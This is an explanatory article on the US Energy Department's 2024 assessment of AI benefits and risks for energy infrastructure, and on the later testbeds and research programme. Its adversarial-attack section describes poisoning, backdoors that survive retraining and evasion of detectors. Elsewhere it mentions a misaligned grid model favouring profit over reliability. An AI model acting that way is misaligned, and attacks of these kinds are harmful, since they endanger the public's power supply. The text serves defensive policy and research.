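# The US Energy Department's 2024 Report on AI Risks to Critical Energy Infrastructure

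## What is the report, and what was it asked to do?

*Potential Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* is an eight-page report that the US Department of Energy released on April 29, 2024. It summarises the department's first assessment of how artificial intelligence (AI) could help or harm the country's electricity, oil and natural gas systems. The department's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER) led the work, under an executive order on AI that President Joe Biden had signed six months earlier.

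CESER's conclusion about AI is mostly favourable. AI could improve nearly every aspect of the energy sector, including its security and reliability, according to the accompanying press release, the Department of Energy's *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* (2024). CESER also warned that AI poses significant risks if companies deploy it "naïvely", as the trade news site Utility Dive reported. It sorted the risks into four categories: unintentional failures, attacks on AI systems, hostile uses of AI, and compromise of the software supply chain. It judged that companies could mitigate most of these risks by following good practice and protecting important data and models, but that some would need further research.

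The word "naïvely" is important, and the department comes closest to explaining it in the press release, which calls for "regularly updated, risk-aware best practice guidance". On that reading, deploying AI naïvely means deploying it without such guidance, much of which did not yet exist in April 2024.

### Critical infrastructure and the agency responsible for it

The executive order adopts the U.S. Code's definition of "critical infrastructure," which covers systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose loss would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. Congress wrote the definition shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). It still reflects that period because it starts from things an enemy might destroy.

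Federal policy divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, including energy. Nuclear reactors and dams each have their own sector, even though both generate electricity.

Every sector has at least one sector risk management agency, the federal agency that leads its protection. For energy this is the Department of Energy, acting through CESER. Under the U.S. Code, the agency offers its expertise to the companies that own and run the infrastructure, assesses and ranks risks to the sector, recommends security measures, shares information about threats, and helps when something goes wrong. It is also the sector's day-to-day contact in the federal government. The section that lists these advisory and coordinating duties gives the agency no new power to order a utility to do anything.

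That matters because private companies own more than 80 percent of US energy infrastructure, by the Department of Energy's figure. CESER therefore works largely through two industry councils, one for electricity and one for oil and natural gas. In the Department of Energy's *From the Director* (2024), published the day after the AI report, CESER's director wrote that about 30 chief executives lead the electricity council and that the whole system depends on keeping communication open between them and the government. An assessment of AI in this sector also depends on open communication, because CESER's main way to learn what AI a pipeline company uses is to ask the company.

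### What Section 4.3 required

The energy report was produced under a paragraph in Section 4.3 of Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023). That paragraph required every sector risk management agency, and every agency with relevant regulatory authority over critical infrastructure, to send the Secretary of Homeland Security an assessment of the risks of using AI in its sector. The first assessment was due within 90 days, with others due at least once a year after that.

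The paragraph required agencies to consider how deploying AI might make infrastructure more vulnerable to critical failures, physical attacks and cyber attacks, and how to mitigate those vulnerabilities. Agencies also had to coordinate with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that looks at risks across sectors, such as a power failure that stops the water pumps.

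The order's paragraph on sector assessments does not require them to cover benefits. CESER added those and put them first in the title. The paragraph also does not require publication, whereas the next one requires the Treasury to issue "a public report" on AI and the security of financial institutions. The energy assessment was originally a document from one part of the government to another.

The report was also of use to the Department of Homeland Security, which had 180 days from the order to work existing guidance on AI risk into safety and security guidelines for infrastructure owners. White House officials were then to coordinate steps towards making some or all of those guidelines mandatory. The sector assessments therefore came at the start of a process that could have led to binding rules, but President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to a note in the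 U.S. Code.

### From the order to the summary

Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023, though the energy report mistakenly gives the date as October 31. The ninetieth day after the signing was a Sunday, and the deadline fell on Monday, January 29, 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit of the sector assessments by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. The agencies lacked full instructions until CISA sent them a template towards the end of 2023, with sections on assessment methods, the uses of AI in the sector, the risks, and ways to mitigate them.

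All the agencies met the deadline. That day, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) reported that nine agencies had submitted assessments covering every critical infrastructure sector, and gave the electric grid as its example of what the assessments were meant to protect.

By then, the Energy Department had prepared its interim assessment. The public report, a much shorter summary of that assessment, came three months later. It is dated Friday, April 26, and the department released it the following Monday. No public copy of the interim assessment is known. The GAO auditors, who read all the sector assessments, considered the contents potentially sensitive and declined to link any finding to a particular sector.

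The eight-page summary and the interim assessment are separate documents. The assessment may contain a method, a probability or a named system that the summary leaves out. Likewise, a criticism of the sector assessments that Homeland Security received does not necessarily apply to the summary.

A third document, *AI for Energy* (2024), is easy to confuse with the CESER report because the Department of Energy released both on the same day under the executive order. *AI for Energy* is about near-term opportunities to use AI in planning, permitting and running the grid, whereas the CESER report is about risk.

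CESER wrote the assessment with support from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a federal research centre in California, and energy companies and other government agencies took part. CESER describes the result as an initial survey, not a comprehensive evaluation. That is a fair description, since the office had 90 days and the energy sector was still trying out AI. The department promised an updated assessment by the end of 2024.

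### What the energy sector might use AI for

The order defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" in pursuit of objectives that people have set. This covers both chatbots and simple statistical models that forecast the next day's electricity demand. Most of the systems that matter in the energy report are more like the forecasting models.

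CESER lists ten broad categories of AI application and classes uses as current, on the horizon, or in the far future. For a reader new to the field, the easiest way to understand these applications is to ask how close the AI comes to moving a physical switch or valve.

Monitoring systems are the AI uses furthest from direct control of energy equipment. A pump or compressor that is wearing out tends to vibrate, heat up or draw power differently before it breaks, and a model trained on sensor readings can detect the change early enough for a crew to replace the part. One of the report's examples is a model that detects physical wear in oil and gas equipment. Another kind of model learns how an energy system normally operates so that it can flag deviations, whether they come from a broken sensor or an intruder.

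The next group of systems makes predictions. Grid operators have to match supply to demand from moment to moment, and they schedule power plants hours or days ahead based on forecasts. With better forecasts of demand, wind or sunshine, they need fewer plants on standby in case the forecast is wrong. CESER also considers predictions of unexpected events such as extreme weather, but it is wary of them because a model has few past examples of rare storms to learn from.

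Closest to the switch are systems that help to operate equipment or operate it themselves, which CESER calls active control.

The other sectors produced similar material. Homeland Security counted more than 150 beneficial uses of AI across all the assessments, and its guidelines sort them into ten categories, which GAO reproduces: operational awareness, performance optimisation, automation of operations, event detection, forecasting, research and development, systems planning, customer service, modelling and simulation, and physical security. These categories cover every sector from farming to finance and are different from the Energy Department's ten, which cover only energy.

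CISA's review of all the assessments also helps explain the timeframes. It found that sectors had mostly adopted AI for functions that were already partly automated, and expected to apply it to more complex functions later. Energy would likely follow roughly the same order, because testing a new controller on a live transmission network is riskier than testing a wear detector alongside a company's usual inspections, where little is lost if the detector works poorly.

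### Active control and the person in the control room

Power systems already use automation. When a fault occurs on a line, a protective relay opens a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second, without anyone approving it first. But a conventional relay follows fixed rules that engineers wrote and can check, whereas a machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data, and it is much harder to predict how it will respond to a situation unlike any in that data. The practical question is therefore how much of a decision to hand over to such a system, and CESER distinguishes three degrees of human involvement.

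Suppose a storm knocks out a transmission line. Its power shifts onto neighbouring lines, and one starts to overheat. To keep that line from failing too, a person or an automated system has to lower the output of one power plant and raise that of another.

With a **human in the loop**, the AI recommends which plants to adjust and how, and an operator decides whether to make the change. With a **human on the loop**, the AI makes the change itself while an operator supervises and can step in. In **autonomous operation**, the AI makes the change with no person involved in the decision.

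The first two arrangements differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. In the first, the AI's recommendation has no effect on the plants until the operator approves it. In the second, the AI's choice stands unless the operator intervenes, so a bad choice can do damage simply because the operator wasn't paying attention.

These distinctions are less clear in practice. An operator who has accepted the last 500 recommendations may accept the next one without much thought, and then human approval is mostly a formality. Supervision has a similar weakness, because it works only if the supervisor has time to intervene. If a disturbance is over in two seconds, nobody can realistically step in, and the system is autonomous for that event whatever its designers call it. Speed is also the main reason to hand over more control, which creates pressure toward greater autonomy.

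CESER concluded that autonomous control of critical systems was unlikely in the near term. This does not rule out autonomous AI in non-critical equipment, or in critical systems in the longer term. The conclusion is a forecast from an initial survey, so it should carry about as much weight as the informed opinion of the participants.

As a forecast, it fits what grid organisations published over the following 16 months. In August 2024 Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, another of the department's research centres, described a future grid that draws on machine learning "but with human expertise in the loop", in PNNL's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024). A year later, ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the operator of most of the Texas grid, presented machine learning in real-time operations as decision support, giving operators recommendations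 so that they can decide faster and with better information. Both documents treat a person making the decision as the normal arrangement, though neither proves that nobody had automated more.

If the forecast is right, it rules out some of the worst near-term outcomes, since an AI system that controls nothing critical cannot black out a region by its own action. It is less reassuring about AI that monitors equipment or advises operators. An operator can reject a bad recommendation, but has nothing to reject if a model that monitors a gas compressor for wear fails to raise an alarm.

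## Which four kinds of risk does the report describe?

The first of CESER's four categories is unintentional failure, in which an AI system causes harm that nobody intended. An example is a wear detector that fails to raise an alarm. The other three categories involve an adversary.

### Unintentional failure

CESER lists bias, extrapolation and misalignment here, and adds the electricity that AI itself uses.

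Bias is a systematic error that a model learns from unrepresentative data. Suppose a utility trains a model to predict transformer failures, but most of its sensors are on new transformers in cities. The training data then include few old rural transformers, and the model may rate those as healthier than they are. Its average accuracy can still look good, because most of the test records also come from new city transformers.

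Extrapolation means using a model in conditions outside the range of its training data. The training data then lie on just one side of the new case, so the model can only continue a pattern that may no longer hold.

In an invented example, a model has learned from past winters that electricity demand rises by 1 GW for each 2 °C fall in temperature, down to −5 °C, where demand is 50 GW. Its data include no colder days. Below −5 °C, real demand rises twice as fast, perhaps because heat pumps lose efficiency and backup heaters switch on. The grid operator schedules enough power plants to meet the forecast and keeps another 3 GW in reserve.

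| Temperature | Predicted demand | Actual demand | Left over after using the 3 GW reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 °C | 50 GW | 50 GW | 3 GW |
| −8 °C | 51.5 GW | 53 GW | 1.5 GW |
| −11 °C | 53 GW | 56 GW | 0 GW |
| −15 °C | 55 GW | 60 GW | 2 GW short |

The reserve covers the error at −8 °C, but at −15 °C the error is larger than the reserve and the operator has to cut power to some customers. The reserve gives little protection in such cold if the operator sized it from the model's past errors, because those errors all come from milder days, when the model was accurate.

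Real forecasts go wrong in similar ways. A benchmark model in *Nonlinear Temperature Sensitivity of Residential Electricity Demand* (2025) predicts that household demand starts to fall once the temperature drops below −13.3 °C, as if people turned their heating down in extreme cold. The invented error is also smaller than the one in Texas in the winter of 2021, when peak demand exceeded the grid operator's "extreme" scenario by 15 GW, or 22 percent, according to a study cited in *Optimized SVR Framework for Electric Load Forecasting* (2025). That error came from a planning scenario rather than an AI model, but a model trained on the same mild history would have had the same problem. The study estimated the chances of temperatures pushing demand past the extreme scenarios at 17 and 19 percent, which is high for scenarios labeled extreme.

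One remedy is a model that forecasts a range and widens it in unfamiliar conditions. A 90 percent range should contain actual demand about nine times in ten. In a test on historical data from the Texas storm of February 2021, the ranges from a standard neural network contained actual demand only 58.3 percent of the time, according to *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026). A model built to estimate its own uncertainty reached 88.9 percent. A wider range gives operators a reason to keep more plants ready before the cold arrives.

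A model can also end up extrapolating without unusual weather, because equipment and customers change after training. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate call this drift and include it among the risks in their *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. Operational technology means the computers and controllers that monitor and run physical equipment.

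Misalignment is a mismatch between the objective a system pursues and what its operators want. CESER's example is a model that puts too much weight on economic gain and too little on grid reliability. Hedreen (2024) reported for S&P Global that CESER considered this risk "especially pronounced" when energy systems are under stress, as in extreme weather. On an ordinary day, a cheap plan for running the power plants is usually also safe, so a badly weighted objective does little harm and nobody notices it. During a storm, the cheap plan is no longer the safe one, and the system's choice between them depends on the weights. AI safety researchers also use "misalignment" for advanced systems that pursue goals of their own, but CESER's example requires only a badly written objective.

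CESER calls the energy use of AI "slightly different" from the rest of the category. A model can work as intended and still strain the grid, because the data centre running it draws so much power. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, another of the department's research centres, had found in a preliminary report that AI accounted for at least half of the growth in US data centres' power demand since 2016, according to Hedreen. This risk would exist even if no energy company used AI, and unlike bias and extrapolation, it can't be reduced by testing models.

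CESER's safeguards against failures of the models themselves include human supervision, which should work better against misalignment than against extrapolation. An experienced operator can see that a proposed schedule leaves too little in reserve, but has no obvious reason to question a plausible-looking forecast of 55 GW on a very cold day.

How much these risks mattered in early 2024 depends on how widely companies used such models. Across all sectors, agencies reported relatively little use of AI for forecasting and optimisation, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*. The energy sector may well have used it more than average, since utilities have long forecast demand with statistical models.

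### Adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack deliberately manipulates an AI system built for a beneficial purpose. CESER names three kinds: poisoning, evasion and data extraction. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts such attacks by whether they happen during a model's training or after its deployment.

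In a poisoning attack, an attacker adds false records to a model's training data, or alters real ones, so that the model learns the wrong pattern. Companies that retrain their models regularly give attackers repeated chances to do this. Vassilev and colleagues describe how operators often retrain systems that detect cyber attacks on industrial equipment, using new data because normal readings shift as a plant ages. If an attacker can add to that data readings that imitate a corrupted sensor, the detector may learn to treat them as normal and miss the real attack later.

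A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the model behaves normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. The attacker generally needs access to both the training data and the data that the deployed model receives, which makes a backdoor harder to plant than ordinary poisoning. It is also harder to find, because a backdoored model can pass every test that doesn't include the trigger, while poisoning that degrades a model overall shows up in its accuracy scores.

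In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a deployed model, without changing the model itself, so that the model misclassifies it. For example, an intruder might disguise malicious network traffic so that a monitoring model classifies it as routine. Researchers have shown that tiny, mathematically calculated changes can fool image classifiers, but real attackers often use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping or blurring images.

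Data extraction also happens after deployment, but it can reveal information without disrupting anything. A model's answers can leak details of its training data, so someone who asks it enough questions may be able to work out what the data contained. CESER is concerned that an adversary could learn sensitive information about an energy system this way. The harm comes later, if the adversary uses the information to choose a target.

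CESER's mitigation is to protect important data and models. This is most useful against poisoning, which requires an attacker to alter the training data. One sector assessment that GAO reviewed, from an unnamed sector, proposed tracking the sources that feed into AI models to check that nobody had compromised them. Keeping a model secret helps less against evasion, because some attacks succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries to a classifier whose inner workings the attacker has never seen. However, a model inside a control room is much harder to query than one that a cloud company sells to the public.

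CESER also acknowledged that existing defences could not guarantee security against sophisticated attacks. That was fair, and NIST's taxonomy explains why. Nobody has proved that the machine-learning methods in common use are secure under stated conditions, as cryptographers have for some of their methods. Developers mostly adopt defences because they seem to work, and stronger attacks then break many of them, including 13 published defences that one research team got around.

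The defences that have held up better have drawbacks. In adversarial training, for instance, developers add manipulated examples to the training data with the correct answers. The resulting model is harder to fool but usually less accurate on ordinary data. A demand forecaster trained this way would make slightly worse forecasts every day, even if nobody ever attacked it.

Grid models may be harder to attack than the research on images suggests. An attacker can change any pixel in an image and the result is still a valid image. Network traffic has to follow rules, and Vassilev and colleagues report that methods designed for images often produce impossible data when researchers apply them to it. Power grid measurements are also constrained, because the power flowing into a junction has to match the power flowing out. A false reading that breaks this rule is easier to catch if someone checks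 for it.

### Hostile applications

In a hostile application, an adversary uses AI against the energy sector. CESER stressed that this might happen whether or not energy companies adopted AI themselves.

CESER lists six hostile uses of AI, covering both digital and physical attacks. They include mounting a cyber attack, planning a physical one, searching large amounts of text for a target's weaknesses, and supporting other technologies such as drones.

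Some of these uses make attacks easier, so that they take less time, money or skill. CESER's example is automated text searching, which reduces the hours and staff an adversary needs for reconnaissance. The attack may be no more damaging than before, but more people can attempt it. Other uses make attacks more effective, so that each attempt is more likely to succeed or does more harm. Pairing AI with drones could have that effect if it let an attacker do something a human pilot could not.

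Suppose, for illustration, that attackers make ten attempts a year on some type of facility and one succeeds. If AI doubles either the number of attempts or the success rate, the expected number of successes rises to two. The two cases call for different defences, however. Basic security at every site helps a lot against a larger number of amateur attempts. So does limiting what strangers can find out, which is one reason CESER planned to examine how much energy data is public. Against fewer, more capable attackers, a company needs stronger protection at its most important sites and a way to keep running when that protection fails.

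According to GAO, CISA's review found that the sector agencies' assessments consistently described AI as a way for adversaries to "expand and enhance" the cyber tactics they already used. Those tactics were already dangerous years before today's AI tools existed. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) mentions the attacks on the Ukrainian power grid in 2015 and 2016.

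### Compromise of the AI software supply chain

An AI system typically combines a company's own code with free software libraries, outside data and often a model that another firm trained. An attacker who corrupts any of those outside components can reach every company that uses it.

This is mostly ordinary software risk. A malicious update to a library that reads data files does the same damage in a demand forecaster as in a billing program, because it gives the attacker control of the computer. The main difference from an adversarial attack is that the attacker doesn't need to exploit the way a model learns from data or responds to it. A company could therefore lose control of a machine even if nobody could poison or evade the model running on it. NIST's taxonomy similarly leaves attacks on the platforms that host AI to conventional cybersecurity.

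AI widens the risk in two ways. First, AI developers rely heavily on a fairly small set of shared libraries, so one compromise can spread far. Second, many developers now start from a foundation model, a large model that one developer trains on broad data and others adapt to their own purposes. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations become more exposed as they rely more on such pre-trained models. Adapting a model may not remove a backdoor, since researchers have designed backdoors that survive when a company retrains the model's last few layers on clean data.

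Shared components are a particular problem for a power grid. Operators normally plan to keep supplying power after losing any one large power plant or line, which works because separate equipment seldom fails at the same time. If 20 utilities use forecasting tools built on the same flawed model, all 20 forecasts could be wrong on the same day.

The mitigation is also mostly ordinary good practice in managing software suppliers. The sector agencies listed supply-chain risk management among their established methods, alongside planning for incidents and training staff. For example, companies can keep an inventory of components and verify that each file is the one its supplier released. These checks work well against tampering in transit, but they are much weaker against a model that was poisoned before the supplier released it, because the file will still match the supplier's copy.

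### How the four compare with the federal categories

CESER had guidance to work from, which CISA sent the agencies in December 2023. It contained three preliminary categories of AI risk, which GAO describes. The first is attacks using AI, in which an adversary uses AI to plan, automate, enhance or scale up a physical or cyber attack. The second is attacks targeting AI systems that support critical infrastructure. The third is failures in design and implementation, which are shortcomings in how people plan, build or run an AI system that make it malfunction or behave in unintended ways.

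| CESER's category | Nearest federal category |
|---|---|
| Unintentional failure | Failures in AI design and implementation |
| Adversarial attacks | Attacks targeting AI systems |
| Hostile applications | Attacks using AI |
| Compromise of the AI software supply chain | No category of its own |

Three of CESER's four categories therefore closely follow the federal ones. The main addition is a separate category for the supply chain. The Department of Homeland Security's April 2024 guidelines for infrastructure owners placed supply-chain vulnerabilities under failures in design and implementation, next to brittleness and statistical bias, according to Hogan Lovells' *Security Snippets*. They also placed AI-enabled compromises of supply chains under attacks using AI.

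CESER's arrangement handles supply-chain risk better, because calling a supply-chain vulnerability a design failure groups sabotage with honest mistakes, and the two need different responses. In either case the company can correct the model, but after sabotage it also has to work out what else the intruder reached. The design-failure label does make some sense, since the buyer could have checked its suppliers more carefully. Zografopoulos and colleagues, writing for a task force of power engineers, also treat supply-chain attacks separately from adversarial attacks on machine learning. Homeland Security kept its three categories in the framework it issued in November 2024, according to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog.

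CESER also adds the energy use of AI, which is an understandable concern for an energy department but fits the federal definition of a design failure poorly, because nothing has malfunctioned. The federal list includes over-reliance and under-reliance on AI as failures. CESER has no heading for either among its unintentional failures, although an operator who approves every recommendation without thinking is a clear case of over-reliance.

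CESER's categories also overlap. An evasion attack designed with AI is both a hostile application and an adversarial attack. A foundation model that arrives with a backdoor involves both poisoning and supply-chain compromise, and NIST's taxonomy lists model poisoning under supply-chain attacks as well as under other headings. Bias caused by poisoned data can look accidental until someone traces the records to their source. Because the categories describe causes, an operator who sees only that a forecast is 5 GW too low can't tell from the error which category applies.

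## What did the report recommend, and what was done?

The summary contains a few general recommendations for addressing these risks and lists eight next steps, nearly all of them for CESER itself. It places no duties on energy companies.

### What CESER recommended

CESER recommended writing best-practice guidance and keeping it up to date, researching ways to mitigate the risks, and analyzing what AI could be used to infer from public energy data.

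The guidance needs regular updates because AI changes quickly. Advice about models that forecast demand is of little use to a company that wants a language model to search its network for intruders. The department didn't name anyone to write the guidance. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate later addressed some of the same issues in their principles for AI in operational technology, but those principles apply to every sector.

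The concern about public data is that documents that are harmless individually can reveal something sensitive when combined. Utilities and government agencies publish maps, planning studies and permit applications. Someone who read a few hundred of them might work out which substation's loss would harm a region most, and AI makes that much reading easy. But withdrawing the documents would hurt the researchers and project developers who rely on them, so it made sense to study the problem before restricting anything.

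CESER calls these "some" of the interim assessment's recommendations, so the longer document may contain others, possibly including measures for companies to take. Any such measures would have been advice, because CESER's role as sector risk management agency doesn't let it order utilities to act.

The Department of Energy press release lists five key next steps "for the energy sector", but all five are tasks for CESER. Some are too vague to check, such as continuing "to serve as a trusted partner".

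### What happened to the promises

Six commitments are specific enough to follow up.

| Commitment | What the public record shows |
|---|---|
| Brief the energy industry | Publicity for the report, but no clear record of briefings |
| Hold listening sessions in summer 2024 | No record found |
| Review public energy data | Outcome unclear |
| Draw up an internal plan | Outcome unclear |
| Explore the use of AI in the Energy Threat Analysis Center | Still only a possibility in the 2026 budget request |
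| Issue an updated assessment by the end of 2024 | No public update found |

The listening sessions were part of a wider plan for energy companies and technical experts to jointly assess what the failure, compromise or malicious use of AI could do to the grid, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces New Actions to Enhance America’s Global Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Web searches turn up no sign that CESER held the sessions. This is weak evidence that it didn't, because CESER talks to companies regularly through its industry councils and such a meeting could easily go unmentioned online.

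CESER does publicise some of its meetings, however. The Department of Energy's *Spring Newsletter* (2024), which CESER sent to state, local, tribal and territorial officials a month after the report came out, covers a roundtable in Honolulu and a workshop on physical attacks in Washington state. It also advertises a CESER-supported podcast for utility regulators about AI and cybersecurity, and has an item on the AI assessment, though the officials who received the newsletter don't run power plants or pipelines.

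Searches also find no updated assessment. CESER may have written one and kept it inside the government, as it did with the interim assessment. If it missed the end-of-2024 deadline, it may have been waiting for better instructions. Homeland Security issued a revised template for the sector assessments in August 2024 and planned further changes in November, according to GAO, and the second yearly assessments were due in January 2025. CESER could reasonably have decided to write one document for both purposes, though there is no public confirmation that it did. Trump's revocation of the executive order can't explain a missed deadline, because it came almost three weeks after the deadline.

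The Energy Threat Analysis Center brings government and industry analysts together to study threats to the energy system. CESER had promised only to explore how programmes like this could use AI. The centre started operating in fiscal year 2025, which began in October 2024, according to the Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response FY 2026 Congressional Justification*. That budget request still listed deep-learning threat detection and autonomous cyber defence among the things that "future developments may include". A year later, in the Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, CESER planned to make the most of the centre's existing tools and develop few new ones.

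Neither budget request lists the public-data review or the internal plan among CESER's activities. But budget requests cover future spending, so a small or finished project might not appear in them.

### The end of the yearly assessments

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 executive actions he cancelled through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which gives no reason specific to AI. The second yearly assessments were due that month.

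The yearly requirement came from the revoked order, so it ended too. Trump also told White House officials to review agencies' actions under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate. That made the energy assessment subject to review but did not automatically withdraw it.

CESER can still assess AI risks, because its authority as sector risk management agency comes from laws that Congress passed in 2002 and 2015, which the president can't revoke. But it is no longer required to assess AI risks in particular every year and send the result to Homeland Security.

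A second White House decision then delayed sector assessments more generally. The day after CESER's summary came out, Biden had issued National Security Memorandum 22, which strengthened the role of the sector agencies. An order Trump signed in March 2025 led to a pause in carrying out the memorandum while officials reviewed it. Homeland Security told GAO that no sector-specific risk assessments can go ahead until the review is complete. As of July 2026, the department expected to finish updating its guidance for AI assessments by March 31, 2027. If new assessments wait for that guidance, they will come more than three years after the first ones.

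In its 2027 budget request, CESER proposes to finish a National Energy Sector Risk Register that would catalogue and grade threats to the sector, including "AI-enabled adversaries". The register is the closest thing to a successor to the 2024 assessment, but as CESER describes it, it is narrower on AI. It clearly covers attackers who use AI, but may not cover failures of a utility's own AI, such as a forecasting model that makes bad predictions in a cold snap.

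### AI-FORTS

Most of CESER's later work on AI belongs to a research programme called Artificial Intelligence for Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems, or AI-FORTS. CESER works on it with the department's national laboratories, utilities and universities. The programme has three pillars, according to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems*:

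- **Secure From AI** is about defending energy infrastructure against attackers who use AI.
- **Secure With AI** is about using AI for defence, for example to detect intruders or help staff respond to an attack.
- **Secure AI** is about protecting the AI systems that energy companies use, because attackers may target them.

When CESER first proposed the programme in the 2026 budget request, one of its three goals was to secure the energy sector *for* AI, which apparently meant protecting the power supply that data centres need. "Secure AI" has since replaced that goal. This brings the programme closer to the 2024 report, which was mainly concerned with what AI might do to the energy system.

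CESER hasn't published a comparison between the pillars and its four risk categories from 2024, so the matches below are an interpretation.

| Risk category in 2024 | Closest AI-FORTS pillar |
|---|---|
| Hostile applications | Secure From AI |
| Adversarial attacks | Secure AI |
| Compromise of the AI software supply chain | Secure AI, in part |
| Unintentional failure | None |

Secure With AI matches none of the risks because it is about a benefit. The supply chain risk only partly matches Secure AI, because CESER's description covers hardening the systems companies use but not the suppliers.

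The main gap is in dealing with unintentional failures. All three pillars are about security, which usually means protection from an adversary, but a model can underestimate demand at −15 °C without being attacked. Although CESER wants AI in energy systems to be "trustworthy", and some of its projects study ordinary errors, a programme built around attackers could easily neglect badly trained forecasting models, which may be a more common problem than attacks.

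Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats*, from August 2026, describes four AI-FORTS projects. One, CyPhyAI, would analyse both computer activity and physical measurements, choose a response to an attack, and then either recommend it or carry it out autonomously. Another, CALYPSO, would explain the likely cause of a threat and how confident the system is, leaving a human in the loop. CESER had thought autonomous control of critical systems unlikely in the near term. CyPhyAI is a research project, so it doesn't disprove that forecast, but CESER is now funding work on a system that could act without a person's approval.

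An older Sandia project, C2E2, uses language models to detect attacks on the grid and find where they come from. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026), it does this with 95 percent accuracy and cuts the time to prepare grid data from two months to a few hours. The department doesn't explain how Sandia measured the accuracy, and the method matters a lot when attacks are rare.

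Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 events on a network are attacks, and that a detector classifies 95 percent of attacks and 95 percent of harmless events correctly. It catches nine or ten of the attacks, but it also raises about 500 false alarms. Fewer than 2 percent of its alarms are real, and staff may soon start to ignore them. C2E2 may do much better, but the 95 percent figure alone isn't enough to tell. Sandia is at least aiming its next phase of research at the right problem, hallucinations, in which a model makes something up. A hallucination could hide a real attack or trigger a false alarm.

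In its descriptions of AI-FORTS, CESER presents the programme as part of President Trump's AI policy and doesn't mention the 2024 report. The report and the programme cover overlapping subjects, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has worked on both. This is some evidence of continuity, but it doesn't show that the report led to the programme.

### Testing models with Mjölnir

Lawrence Livermore hosts two testbeds for CESER. The first, Mjölnir, tests how AI models for energy operations, planning and grid management hold up under attack. CESER had proposed such a testbed in its 2026 budget request, and the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) lists one at Livermore among the department's uses of AI. Mjölnir launched in April 2026, according to the department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026).

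A utility or technology company uploads a model to Mjölnir and chooses which adversarial tests to run. Mjölnir then measures how easily an attacker could manipulate the model or extract private information from it. Users can also see how an attack would affect the energy application that depends on the model, and compare several models under the same conditions.

Suppose a utility is choosing between two models that forecast electricity demand. On ordinary data, model A's average error is 2 percent and model B's is 3 percent. The utility uploads both and runs the same attack on each, slightly altering the temperature readings they receive. A's average error rises to 15 percent and B's to 5 percent. The utility might now prefer B, especially if outsiders could tamper with its weather data. These numbers are invented, but adversarial training involves the same trade-off between accuracy on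 ordinary data and accuracy under attack.

A good result on Mjölnir means that a model withstood the attacks in the test. It doesn't guarantee that the model would withstand a new one, and it doesn't measure how likely an attack is. A utility needs to know both before deciding how much accuracy to give up for protection.

### Testing agents with Stormbreaker

Stormbreaker builds on Mjölnir and tests two newer kinds of AI in power systems and operational technology, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (July 2026). These are large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and agents, which use such models to carry out tasks with software tools.

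A conventional benchmark gives several models the same fixed set of problems, which makes the models easy to compare. But an agent's performance also depends on its instructions, its tools and the network it works in, so an agent that does well on a benchmark may do badly in a real control centre. Stormbreaker uses two methods to deal with this.

In **configuration transfer**, testers change one or more parts of the setup and measure the effect. Suppose an agent finds the compromised controller in nine out of ten simulated substations. The testers take away its map of the network and change nothing else, and the agent now finds the controller in only four. They can conclude that the agent depends heavily on the map, and a utility with poor network records would know to be careful with it. If the testers had also rewritten the agent's instructions, they couldn't have told which change caused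 the drop.

In **limit discovery**, testers make a scenario harder until the system fails. They might start with a small network and an obvious intruder, then add equipment and background traffic and disguise the intruder better. Two agents that both pass the easy version can fail at very different levels of difficulty, a difference that would not show up with an ordinary pass mark.

CESER intends Stormbreaker for questions about both attack and defence. Testers could find out how strong a substation's defences must be to keep an AI agent out. The result would apply only to the setup they tested, so a real attacker with a better model or better tools might still get in. Testers can use configuration transfer to find out how much such changes matter.

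CESER published no test results with either launch, so it is too early to say how useful the testbeds are. Companies are also not required to use them. CESER had to describe many risks in general terms in the 2024 report, and the testbeds could improve on that by measuring risks for particular models.

### CESER's plan and budget

AI-FORTS falls under the first goal of CESER's strategic plan for fiscal years 2026 to 2030, to "develop world-class security technologies". The plan also covers making infrastructure more resilient and improving coordination between federal agencies during disruptions, according to the trade news site MeriTalk.

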